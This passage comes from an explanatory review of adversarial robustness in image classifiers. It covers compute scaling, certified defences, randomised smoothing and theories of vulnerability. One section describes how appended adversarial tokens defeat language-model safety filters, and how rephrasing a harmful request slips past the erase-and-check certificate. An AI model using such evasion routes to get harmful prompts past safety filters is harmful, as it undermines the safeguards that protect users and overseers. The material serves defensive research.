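Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and L combines the network's performance on attacked and unaltered images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the training data grows. E is the part of L that remains however large both become. For artificial images of perfect quality, the fitted values were A = 6.69, α = 0.24, B = 9.89, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48.

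Robust accuracy also closely followed the loss L, at about 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L. Setting L = 0.48 gives 0.898, so according to the formula, even an infinitely large network with unlimited perfect training images would level off near 90%.

That ceiling is an extrapolation far beyond anything the team trained, and it depends on the image quality and the formula assumed. For images from one of their best generators, E was 0.56, which lowers the ceiling to about 84%. An alternative formula fitted to the same kind of data gave an E of 0.52 for perfect images, which would put the ceiling at about 87%.

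The small exponents matter more in practice than the exact ceiling. Halving the first term takes 2^(1/0.24), or about 18, times as many weights. Halving the second takes 2^(1/0.23), or about 20, times as many images. Training computation is proportional to N × D, so halving both terms takes roughly 370 times as much computation. For a network like the 2024 record-holder, the formula predicts a gain of only about five percentage points in robust accuracy.

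Each training step in Bartoldson and colleagues' method uses about nine times as much compute as an ordinary step. An ordinary step uses about as much as three runs of the network, one to get its answer and the equivalent of two more to compute the gradient for the weights. Their ten attack steps use the equivalent of 20 runs. The method also needs one run on the unaltered image and the equivalent of six for the final weight update, for a total of 27.

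The team's record network had 366 million weights and trained on 500 million images, including some repeats, or 10,000 times as many as in the original training set. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The team estimated that reaching human performance with existing methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited training images. Running that many operations would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time about 3,000 years.

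The estimate assumes that the methods stay the same, and better ones could reduce the computation needed. Bartoldson and colleagues found some gains in efficiency themselves. Their formula indicated that the 2023 record-holder was too large for its training data. With the same computation, they trained a network less than a third of its size on more images and reached 71.59%, about one point higher. They concluded that real progress would need more efficient training algorithms and better network designs. Gains of that kind are useful, but they are tiny compared with the factor of several hundred million between the computation used in their record run and the estimate for human performance.

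### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

The 10³⁰ estimate refers to human performance, which turned out to be lower than 100%. AutoAttack defeated Bartoldson and colleagues' record network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test photographs. Three members of the team labelled the altered versions of these photographs and then the originals. Their average accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images, and each of them did at least 21% worse. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling in the formula.

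Some of the altered images no longer showed what their labels described. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one rater chose it with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of those, the attack had made the image look like a different category, and most raters made the same mistake as the network. One altered horse looked like a dog. The other invalid images no longer showed anything clearly.

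The benchmark's definition of the problem is flawed, because a change of up to 8/255 can sometimes alter what one of its small photographs shows, and a classifier that reports the new content is marked wrong. This seldom matters for weakly defended networks, which an attack can fool without changing what the picture appears to show. To fool a robust network, an attack has to alter features that people also rely on.

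So 100% robust accuracy is the wrong target for this benchmark, and measuring progress against it makes defences look worse than they are. The network's robust accuracy of 73.71% is about 17 points below the estimated human score and 26 below a perfect score. Without the 727 invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

The problem remains unsolved. The network misclassified all of the other 1,902 images, 19% of the test set, though they were still recognisable by the team's rule. The human estimate is also rough, because it comes from a small sample of three raters from a single research team, who made mistakes on some of the originals as well. The attack targeted the network, so the raters' score shows how much of each picture survived, not how well people would resist an attack aimed at them.

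A better benchmark would allow only changes that leave the correct label intact, as Bartoldson and colleagues recommend, but somebody has to decide which changes qualify. The team also found that even the weaker attacks used during training can produce invalid images, where the correct label has changed, so a network may sometimes be learning to call a picture of a dog a horse.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

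Adversarially trained networks make more mistakes on unaltered photographs. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of them correctly with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Later records improved both numbers, and the top-ranked networks now reach about 93.6% on unaltered photographs. Papers usually include that figure beside the robust accuracy but rarely include an undefended network's accuracy for comparison.

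*VanillaBench* supplies the comparison for 186 defended models in four settings. CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 categories, and ImageNet has larger ones in 1,000. Gaps are in percentage points of clean accuracy:

| Setting | Models | Average gap to the best ordinary model | Average gap to an ordinary model of the same or similar design | Clean and robust accuracy of the most robust model |
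|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per colour value | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 93.6% and 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 95.51% and 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per colour value | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 75.13% and 44.78% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per colour value | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 78.80% and 62.12% |

The gap to the best ordinary model overstates how much adversarial training itself lowers accuracy, because some ordinary models have better designs or were trained on far more data. Comparing models of the same or similar design is fairer, though about half of these comparisons use a similar design because no exact match was available. With exact matches only, the average gaps range from 4 to 14 points.

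None of the 186 models matches the best ordinary model. Only two beat the ordinary model that *VanillaBench* paired them with, each by about 0.4 points. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the smallest gap to the best ordinary model is 4.3 points, achieved by a system that combines the outputs of a robust classifier and an ordinary one.

Losing a few points of accuracy can multiply a classifier's errors. The most robust CIFAR-10 network mislabels 6.4% of unaltered photographs, almost thirteen times the 0.5% mislabelled by the best ordinary classifier. A developer who expects few attacks may reasonably decide that the robustness isn't worth the extra errors. The accuracy gap has shrunk, but researchers still disagree about whether some of it is unavoidable.

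### Changes the network did not train on

Adversarial training improves a network's answers on the changes that the training attack can make, but it gives no particular reason to expect protection against others. A person would hardly notice if a photograph moved sideways by one pixel, but at a sharp edge between black and white, this changes some colour values by the full brightness range, 32 times the usual per-value budget. A change that is small by Euclidean distance can also far exceed that budget, since a distance of 0.5 concentrated in a single colour value moves that value by half the brightness range.

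Adversarially trained networks are also vulnerable to larger changes of the kind used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, allowing attacks to change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range. The network kept 89.3% accuracy at that limit, but accuracy dropped sharply when they allowed slightly larger changes.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested how well training on some visible changes to images protects a network against others. They trained a standard network for three more passes through its training data, with coloured geometric patterns laid over half the images. Networks trained this way coped with new shapes but not with new colours. Six people who labelled images overlaid with one of these patterns were more than 93% accurate, even when the pattern was at its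 strongest.

The same team compared 36 existing image models on several kinds of visible change, including overlaid patterns, pasted objects and artistic styles. On average, attacks succeeded about 3 percentage points less often against models with ten times as much training data, and about 13 points less often against models with ten times as many weights. The larger models also tended to have more data, so these two effects are hard to separate. None of the attacks used a model's gradient to search for its weaknesses, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

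Dai and colleagues got worse results in a broader comparison in 2023, which tested 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Talluri reports that accuracy fell below random guessing when the attacker could choose the worst attack for each model. The models' average results were much better, but an average hides the weakness an attacker would choose. The worst-case figure depends on which attacks and strengths the researchers include, and a strong enough attack will defeat any classifier.

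One response is to keep adding new kinds of attack to the training. In 2025 Dai and colleagues described a way to do this without losing much of the protection learned earlier, and tested it on more than 100 combinations of attacks. Talluri notes that the method offers no assurance against kinds of attack outside the training set. The network can learn to resist a kind of change only after the trainer has thought of it and written an attack that searches for it.

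### The return on effort

By 2020, RobustBench's maintainers had counted more than 2,000 papers on adversarial robustness. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by about 22 percentage points between the 2017 method and the best result of late 2020, and by about 9 more by 2024. A classifier that withstands every attack in a strong suite on three out of four images is far better than one that withstands them on none. Progress was steady enough for researchers to fit a formula to it.

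The computation required rose much faster than the accuracy. The record run of 2024 used thousands of times more images than the original training set, for what the researchers who ran it call a toy problem. If their formula holds, the next five percentage points of accuracy would take several hundred times as much computation. Researchers might find methods that need less, as they have before, and the filter that gave the current record needed no new training run of that size.

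More of the same effort would not produce a guarantee. The 75.28% figure means that AutoAttack failed on about 7,528 of 10,000 photographs, but a better attack might succeed on some of those. An attacker can also start with one of the other 2,472.

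## Certified robustness: proofs for small neighbourhoods

A certificate rules out the better attack that nobody has found yet. If a program proves that no change within the budget alters a classifier's label for an image, every attack within that budget fails on that image, including attacks invented later. Formally, the proof establishes that

for every x′ with distance(x, x′) ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

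This is the robustness property defined at the start, with the classifier's own answer f(x) in place of the correct label y. Benchmarks also take the correct label into account by reporting certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds.

### Following intervals through a network

Bound propagation works out the range of values that each part of a network can take while the input varies within the budget. Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons, each of which forms a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero:

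h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂).

The score is s = h₁ − h₂, and the label is "cat" when s is above zero. For the input (0.5, 0.4), h₁ is 0.9, h₂ is 0.1 and s is 0.8.

Suppose an attacker may change each input by up to 0.1. Then x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. Their sum, and therefore h₁, lies between 0.7 and 1.1. Their difference lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.3. The score is therefore at least 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. This is above zero, so the label is certified for all of the infinitely many allowed inputs.

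With a budget of 0.25, the same arithmetic puts h₁ between 0.4 and 1.4 and h₂ between 0 and 0.6. The lower bound on the score is now −0.2, so the proof fails. But the network is still robust at this budget, because no allowed input has a score below 0.3. The bound is too low because it combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.25, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.75. Interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent, and the resulting error grows with every layer.

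Exact verification avoids the error by splitting the problem into cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and the score is 2x₂, which is at least 0.3. If x₁ is smaller than x₂, then h₂ is zero and the score is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.4. The score is positive in both cases, so the label is certified at 0.25 after all.

The example needed two cases because one neuron could be on or off. Each further neuron of that kind can double the number of cases, so 100 of them could require about 10³⁰. As Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) explain in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, the exact problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids this growth in the worst case. The best verifiers compute quick bounds first and split into cases only where those bounds are too loose. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld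 and Kolter wrote that they knew of no exact method that worked on networks with more than about 100,000 neurons. Even networks of that size could be verified only after special training that limited what they could learn.

### Training a network so that proofs succeed

Adversarial training does not make a network easy to verify. Melis and colleagues trained a network that kept 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. They then gave a leading verifier 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten images, and it proved none of them robust.

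The remedy is to train networks so that their robustness is easier to prove. For any image, the true worst-case loss lies between the loss that an attack finds and the loss computed from interval bounds. Adversarial training lowers the attack loss, and interval training, introduced in 2018, lowers the interval loss. Surprisingly, training with tighter bounds has consistently produced worse networks than training with plain intervals, apparently because tighter bounds make the loss harder to minimise. Recent methods minimise a weighted mixture of the attack loss and the interval loss.

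Melis and colleagues used such a mixture to train a second network of the same design, with the first one as its teacher:

| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0% |
| Student trained for proofs | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The student's true robust accuracy on these images must lie between 35.84% and 36.69%. Attacks alone could not have established the lower bound. Achieving bounds this close reduced clean accuracy by 20 percentage points.

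Certified accuracy is low in absolute terms. The highest figure in the same comparison is 40.39%, from SortNet, a network with a specialised design, while the best empirical robust accuracy at this budget is 75.28%. Progress has also been slow. The 2018 interval method, with later improvements to its training, reaches 35.28%, about half a point below the 2026 result for a network of standard design. At a budget of 2/255, the newer methods have helped more, raising certified accuracy from 55.99% to 65.08%.

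Proofs do much better on easy tasks. For handwritten digits, Melis and colleagues certified 93.98% of test images against changes of up to 0.3 of the brightness range. That is more than the 89.3% that Mądry and colleagues' network classified correctly under attack in 2017.

### Limiting how fast the score can change

Another kind of proof limits how much a network's output can change when its input changes. A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than K times that distance. A two-way classifier with score s and constant K therefore keeps its label for every input change smaller than |s|/K in Euclidean distance.

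Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives an upper limit on the constant of the whole network. In the two-neuron example, the first layer stretches any change by a factor of √2, replacing negative values with zero never stretches it, and the final subtraction can stretch it by √2 again. K is therefore at most 2, and the certified distance is 0.8/2 = 0.4. No larger distance could be certified, because lowering x₂ from 0.4 to 0 brings the score to zero. The limit is exact here because the first layer stretches changes in every direction equally. In ordinary networks, the layers stretch some directions far more than others, and the product is usually much too large.

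Researchers therefore build networks from orthogonal matrices, which preserve all distances. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (*LipNeXt*, 2026) found a way to keep the matrices orthogonal during training with less computation, and used it to train networks with up to two billion weights. On CIFAR-10, for a Euclidean distance of 36/255 (about 0.14), their best network achieves 81.7% certified accuracy and 92.7% clean accuracy. The best comparable networks from 2021 in their tables reached around 62% certified accuracy, but without the artificial training images that the 2026 network used. At three times the distance, the 2026 network's certified accuracy falls to 55.8%.

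On ImageNet, their two-billion-weight network has a certified accuracy of 41.2% at the smaller distance. For a distance of 1, they trained a separate network of the same size, which reached 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier method. Hu and colleagues found that certified accuracy kept rising with network size. In tests on 400 of the ImageNet categories, making the layers four times as wide raised it from 22.9% to 30.0% at distance 1. The wider network has roughly 16 times as many weights, so the gain is modest for the increase in size here too.

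### Randomised smoothing

Unlike the methods so far, which analyse a network's weights, randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box and builds a new classifier around it. Given an image, the smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, labels the result with the original network, and repeats this many times. It then returns the most common label. Cohen and colleagues proved how far an attacker can move the image, in Euclidean distance, without changing that label.

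Let p be the probability that the network labels a noisy copy of image x "cat". When an attacker shifts the image by δ, the noisy copies shift by δ too. We don't know where the wrongly labelled copies lie, so the proof must cover the worst arrangement. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the worst arrangement puts all of them on the far side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ, where the shift most increases the probability of drawing them.

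Let t be the position of a noisy copy along the direction of δ, measured from x. Before the shift, t is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse function. For the "cat" side to contain a share p of the copies, the boundary must lie at t = σ·Φ⁻¹(p). After the shift, the mean of t is ‖δ‖, the length of the shift, so the probability of "cat" is

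Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

"Cat" is certain to remain the most common label while this exceeds one half, which is the case when Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ is above zero. The certified radius is therefore

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. If p is 0.9, R drops to 0.64. The formula can't be improved without knowing more about the network, because the worst arrangement could occur.

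For a neural network, nobody can calculate p exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a lower limit with 99.9% confidence. Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so up to ten false certificates over 10,000 images would be unsurprising.

Sampling also limits the radius. Suppose all n copies receive the same label. If the true probability of that label were p, this would happen with probability pⁿ, so the lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence is the value for which pⁿ = 0.001. With n = 100,000, this bound is about 0.99993 and R is about 3.8σ. Even a classifier that gives every input the same label, and so is robust at any radius, gets no larger certificate. Ten times as many copies would raise the maximum radius only to about 4.3σ. Adding more noise also raises it, but noisier images are harder to classify.

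The proof covers the ideal smoothed classifier, which would take a vote over infinitely many copies. A deployed version might use 100 and abstain when the vote is close. Cohen and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can make the vote close and so force the system to abstain repeatedly, which the certificate does not prevent.

### Certified accuracy since 2019

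Smoothing was the first method to give certificates for full-size ImageNet photographs, because it works with a network of any size or design. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) compiled the results of earlier methods. The table combines some of those earlier results with the paper's own result and a later one. Distances are Euclidean.

| Year | Main change | CIFAR-10, distance 0.5 | ImageNet, distance 0.5 | ImageNet, distance 1 |
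|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | First smoothing certificates | 2% | 16% | – |
| 2019 | The radius formula above | 43% | 49% | 37% |
| 2022 | Combining several networks | 60.4% | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| 2022 | Removing the noise with a diffusion model | 65.5% | 71.1% | 54.3% |
| 2022 | DensePure, a costlier diffusion method | – | – | 67.0% |

The first large gain came from tighter proofs, which certified larger radii for the same classifiers. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues improved the results again by using better models that had been built for other purposes. They added noise to an image, had an existing diffusion model remove it in one step, and passed the result to an existing classifier. For ImageNet, they trained no models themselves. Diffusion-based purification, the defence that collapsed in 2025, also combines a diffusion model with a classifier, but the smoothing certificate doesn't use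 gradients, so errors in computing them can't inflate it.

Results since then are harder to rank. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) still lists DensePure as the best method on ImageNet. It also reports 78.2% for its own method on CIFAR-10 at distance 0.5, which would be a large advance. But that figure is not a proof, because it relies on an estimate of a network's Lipschitz constant. If the estimate is too low, the certified distance is too large. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) claims the best certified accuracy among the methods it compares, with 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at distance 0.75, but a method in Carlini and colleagues' table had already reached 52.4%.

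At distance 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the best empirical robust accuracy is 87.28%, about 22 points above the 65.5% in the table. The gap may include both images that a stronger attack would make the model misclassify and images that are robust but that nobody can prove robust, in unknown proportions.

Certificates are also slow to compute. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. Emmanouilidis and colleagues measured 36 minutes per image for DensePure. At that rate, 10,000 images would take more than eight months on the same hardware. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a method that reduces the time for ordinary smoothing by nearly a factor of ten.

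### What lies outside a certificate

Certified accuracy drops quickly as the stated distance grows. On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues report 71.1% at a distance of 0.5, 29.5% at 2 and 13.1% at 3. These distances allow only small changes to an image. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a distance of 1 is enough to change 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255, or 100 pixels by 25 steps. An ImageNet photograph at the usual size has about 50,000 pixels.

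This leaves out attacks that other parts of the field treat as routine. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, far beyond the 0.5 in the table. On ImageNet, changing every value by 4/255 moves the image about 6.1, twice the largest distance for which Carlini and colleagues reported any certificates. Cohen and colleagues ran a gradient-based attack on a smoothed ImageNet classifier and found adversarial examples once they allowed changes well beyond the certified radius.

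Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover rotated or shifted pictures either. They also stress that a certificate is no evidence that the label is right. A classifier that labels every image "cat" would receive a certificate for each one. Benchmarks avoid this problem by comparing the label with the correct answer, but a deployed system has no correct answer to compare it with. If an attacker has changed a picture of a dog enough that the system confidently labels it "cat", the system may well certify that label.

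A certificate helps if the attacker is limited to changes of size at most ε. The original image then lies within ε of the one received, so a certified radius above ε means that the attack did not change the label. The network may still have mislabelled the original image, and no proof about the network can establish that the attacker is limited to ε. Cullen and colleagues add that publishing certificates can help attackers, because each one marks out a region they needn't search. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

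### Certificates for language models

The same kind of proof exists for language models, but it covers added words instead of altered pixels. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, start from a safety filter, a model that classifies a prompt as harmful or safe. Used alone, one such filter detected no harmful prompts after a gradient-guided search added 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of each.

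Their procedure, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter flags any version, the system blocks the prompt. The proof is that if an attacker appends at most d tokens to a harmful prompt, one of the versions checked is the original prompt, so the system blocks the altered prompt whenever the filter flags the original. The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's ordinary detection rate on unaltered harmful prompts. Kumar and colleagues measured 92% for a filter based on the language model Llama 2 and 100%, on 120 test prompts, for a smaller model trained for the task.

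The procedure's running time depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a block of up to d tokens at the end, the filter checks only d shortened versions of the prompt. If the attacker can scatter tokens anywhere, the filter has to check every version with up to d tokens removed. A 50-token prompt has about 18 million such versions when d is 6. In tests with the smaller filter, the average time per prompt rose from 0.32 seconds for two scattered tokens to 28 seconds for six. More checks also make false alarms more likely, because a safe prompt gets through only if the filter accepts every version. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the Llama 2 version still accepted 97% of safe prompts.

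Certificates based on randomised smoothing also exist for text. Kumar and colleagues compared their method with smoothing and obtained much stronger certificates, partly because their method only has to guard against harmful prompts being passed as safe, since an attacker has little reason to make a safe prompt look harmful. Older certificates for text classifiers typically assume that the attacker only swaps words for listed synonyms or makes other small edits, so they don't cover an attacker who adds a long string of new text.

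The erase-and-check guarantee doesn't cover attackers who add more than d tokens, though they would still have to fool the filter on every shortened version. More seriously, it doesn't cover attackers who rewrite the request. The proof requires that removing the added tokens leaves the original harmful prompt, word for word. If someone rephrases the request so that the filter no longer recognises it, removing tokens won't recover the original, and rephrasing is very easy. The certificate also uses the filter's definition of "harmful", so it inherits all of the filter's mistakes.

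These restrictions made a proof possible. Rando and colleagues see little hope of developing principled defences for language models without such limits.

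## Why the problem has stayed hard: competing explanations

The best published defence for CIFAR-10 still fails on about a quarter of the test photographs. Whether more work could eliminate these failures depends on what causes them. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) listed four possible reasons why every known classifier was vulnerable: no robust classifier exists; one exists, but finding it takes too much training data; one exists, but finding it takes an infeasible amount of computation; or researchers have not found the right algorithm yet.

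Theorists have since found support for all four explanations. Their theorems are about simplified problems, so the dispute is mostly over which of those problems resemble real photographs.

### The geometry of high-dimensional space

The most pessimistic explanation relies on concentration of measure, the tendency of random points in high-dimensional space to lie close to any boundary that divides them evenly. For example, points made of 3,072 independent standard normal numbers typically lie at a distance of about 55 from the centre. For any classifier that splits them in half, at least 95% of the points lie within a distance of 2 of the boundary. Bubeck and colleagues describe a 2018 theorem by Fawzi and colleagues that extends this to images. If a smooth function generates the images from such random numbers, no classifier can resist small changes to them.

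The main objection is that people seem to classify photographs robustly. Changes that ruin a network's accuracy rarely affect a person's, so a robust classifier apparently exists, and the theorem's assumptions must fit photographs badly. This is good evidence but not conclusive, because nobody can compute a person's gradient to search for changes that would fool them. Bartoldson and colleagues cite experiments in which small changes designed to fool robust networks also misled people.

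Input dimension, the number of values in each input, may still make the problem harder without making it impossible. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports experimental evidence that it affects both how adversarial examples arise and how easily an attacker can make a model output a particular wrong label.

### A trade-off with accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on one artificial task. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1. It has one strongly predictive feature, which equals y with probability 0.95, and many weakly predictive ones, each normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is tiny.

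Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues and η is 0.03. A single clue barely helps predict the label, but the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each clue by 0.06 can move that mean to −0.03y, which makes a classifier that relies on the average wrong 99.9% of the time.

Combining the clues doesn't solve the problem. Consider an input whose strong clue points to +1 and whose weak clues point to −1. Without an attacker, the label is almost certainly −1 and the strong clue is wrong, as it is in 5% of cases. With an attacker, the label may be +1, because the attacker can reverse the weak clues in the 95% of cases where the strong clue is correct. The classifier receives the same input in both situations, so it must give the same answer. To be accurate without an attacker, it must answer −1, but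 that answer is wrong in the attacked situation, which can be 19 times as common. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 19 times the error rate on unaltered inputs. A classifier with 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. More data can't change this limit, because it comes from the task itself.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that photographs in different categories are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. They compared every CIFAR-10 test image with every training image from another category. Even the closest pair differed by 0.22 of the brightness range in at least one colour value, seven times the usual limit of 8/255 on an attacker's changes. If all images in different categories are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each image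 to the category with the nearest member will make no errors under changes smaller than r, because an altered image is still less than r from its own category and more than r from every other.

Constructing that classifier requires knowing every possible image in each category, so the proof shows that a robust classifier exists but not how to learn one. Tsipras and colleagues had also pointed out that, even if a perfect classifier exists, real networks might get some of their accuracy from fragile clues and would lose that accuracy when trained to ignore them.

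Yang and colleagues blamed the trade-off between accuracy and robustness on training methods that generalise poorly. Their adversarially trained network correctly labelled about 93% of attacked training images but only 44% of attacked test images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised the robust accuracy of a TRADES network from 48.6% to 52.3% and slightly improved its clean accuracy. The best published defences have also improved on both measures since 2017. If photographs do impose a trade-off, the earlier defences were still far from the point where improving one measure must lower the other.

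### Useful features that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that real photographs contain fragile clues like those in the artificial task. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label,

E[y · f(x)] > 0,

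and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed change,

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

The average of the weak clues above is useful because the first quantity is positive (0.03), but it is not robust because the second is negative (−0.03). Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, so it does not favour ears and tails over a faint pattern that predicts the label equally well.

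To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They took each CIFAR-10 photograph, chose a new category at random, altered the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that category, and labelled it accordingly. A picture that plainly showed a dog might carry the label "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

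In a harder version, every image from one category received the same wrong label, so all the dogs might be labelled as cats. A network that relied on what the pictures visibly showed would get nearly every test image wrong, but the new network got 43.7% right. The tiny changes to the images must have contained real information about the categories, because nothing else in the training set could have taught the network the correct labels.

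This also helps explain why one attack often fools several networks, since they can all learn the same fragile features. Among five network designs, transferred attacks most often fooled those that had learned most from the relabelled images.

But fragile features don't account for every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't use these features, and that a new network can't learn to classify from those examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one particular set of weights. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a different main cause. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and a small change can disturb many of them together. In toy models, changing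 either superposition or robustness changed the other. In a full-sized image network, they tested only one direction and found that adversarial training changed superposition.

If Ilyas and colleagues are right about most adversarial examples, improving ordinary training would not remove them. Training would have to penalise fragile features explicitly, as adversarial training does for the input changes it covers.

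### The amount of training data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a task in which each input consists of d numbers. The input is the label y times a fixed pattern with entries of size about 1, plus normal noise of standard deviation about d^(1/4). A single labelled example is enough to build a linear classifier with 99% accuracy. But most of each weight in that classifier is noise, and an attacker can exploit all the weights together, as in the earlier linear example.

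Averaging n examples reduces the noise in each weight to about d^(1/4)/√n. A typical score is about d, and the attack shifts it by about ε × d × d^(1/4)/√n. The attack therefore fails only if, ignoring constant factors,

n > ε²√d.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better than this. For a fixed ε and inputs of 3,072 values, robustness takes tens of times as much data as accuracy. When every value is either black or white, rounding each altered value back to the nearer of the two makes the extra data unnecessary, which may be why robustness was much easier to achieve on handwritten digits. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that unlabelled examples can supply the extra data in the artificial task.

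Bubeck and colleagues doubted that a lack of data was the obstacle. They proved that if a robust classifier exists, a learner with unlimited computing power can find it from a number of examples that grows only logarithmically with the number of candidate classifiers. Schmidt and colleagues' task has about 2^d candidates, so roughly d examples are enough.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, found a task where robustness does need enormous amounts of data. Each input is a series of values that are +1 or −1, followed by a tiny copy of the label. An arbitrary rule assigns a label to every combination of the +1s and −1s. A classifier can be accurate by using only the copy, but an attacker can erase the copy, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule. With 22 values besides the copy, there are about 4.2 million combinations. A training set of 50,000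 examples covers about 1% of them, and the classifier can do no better than chance on the rest, so its average robust accuracy is below 51%. Each additional value doubles the data required.

The two results are compatible because Prach and Lampert allow vastly more possible rules than Bubeck and colleagues. Photographs are probably closer to the easier case. Generative models of manageable size can produce convincing photographs, which suggests the rules behind them are far from arbitrary.

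Prach and Lampert found that more data reliably raised robust accuracy on three image datasets. But Bartoldson and colleagues found that the returns shrink quickly, so a shortage of data is only part of the explanation.

### The cost of finding a robust classifier

Finding a robust classifier may take too long even if one exists and the data are sufficient to identify it. Bubeck and colleagues proved that this can happen for statistical query algorithms, which query the data only for averages, such as the average gradient of the loss, and receive slightly inexact answers. Most common learning methods fit this description, including gradient descent. In the task they constructed, such an algorithm can quickly learn an accurate classifier but needs a number of queries exponential in the input dimension d to learn a robust one.

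Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, obtained a similar result for all efficient algorithms under a standard cryptographic assumption. In their construction, inputs in one class start with a 0, followed by the output of a pseudorandom generator, a program whose output no efficient test can distinguish from random bits. Inputs in the other class start with a 1, followed by truly random bits. Reading the first bit gives perfect accuracy. But if an attacker sets that bit to 0, the classifier has to distinguish the generator's output from random bits, so learning a robust classifier would mean breaking the generator. A robust classifier still exists, because somebody with the generator's secret key can tell the two apart.

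Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, strengthened these results but also raised the main objection to applying them to images. They proved that any task with this kind of hardness can be used to build cryptography, and it would be very surprising if sorting photographs of cats and dogs provided a way to encrypt messages. They suggest that when a natural task has a robust classifier, there is also an efficient way to find it that researchers haven't discovered.

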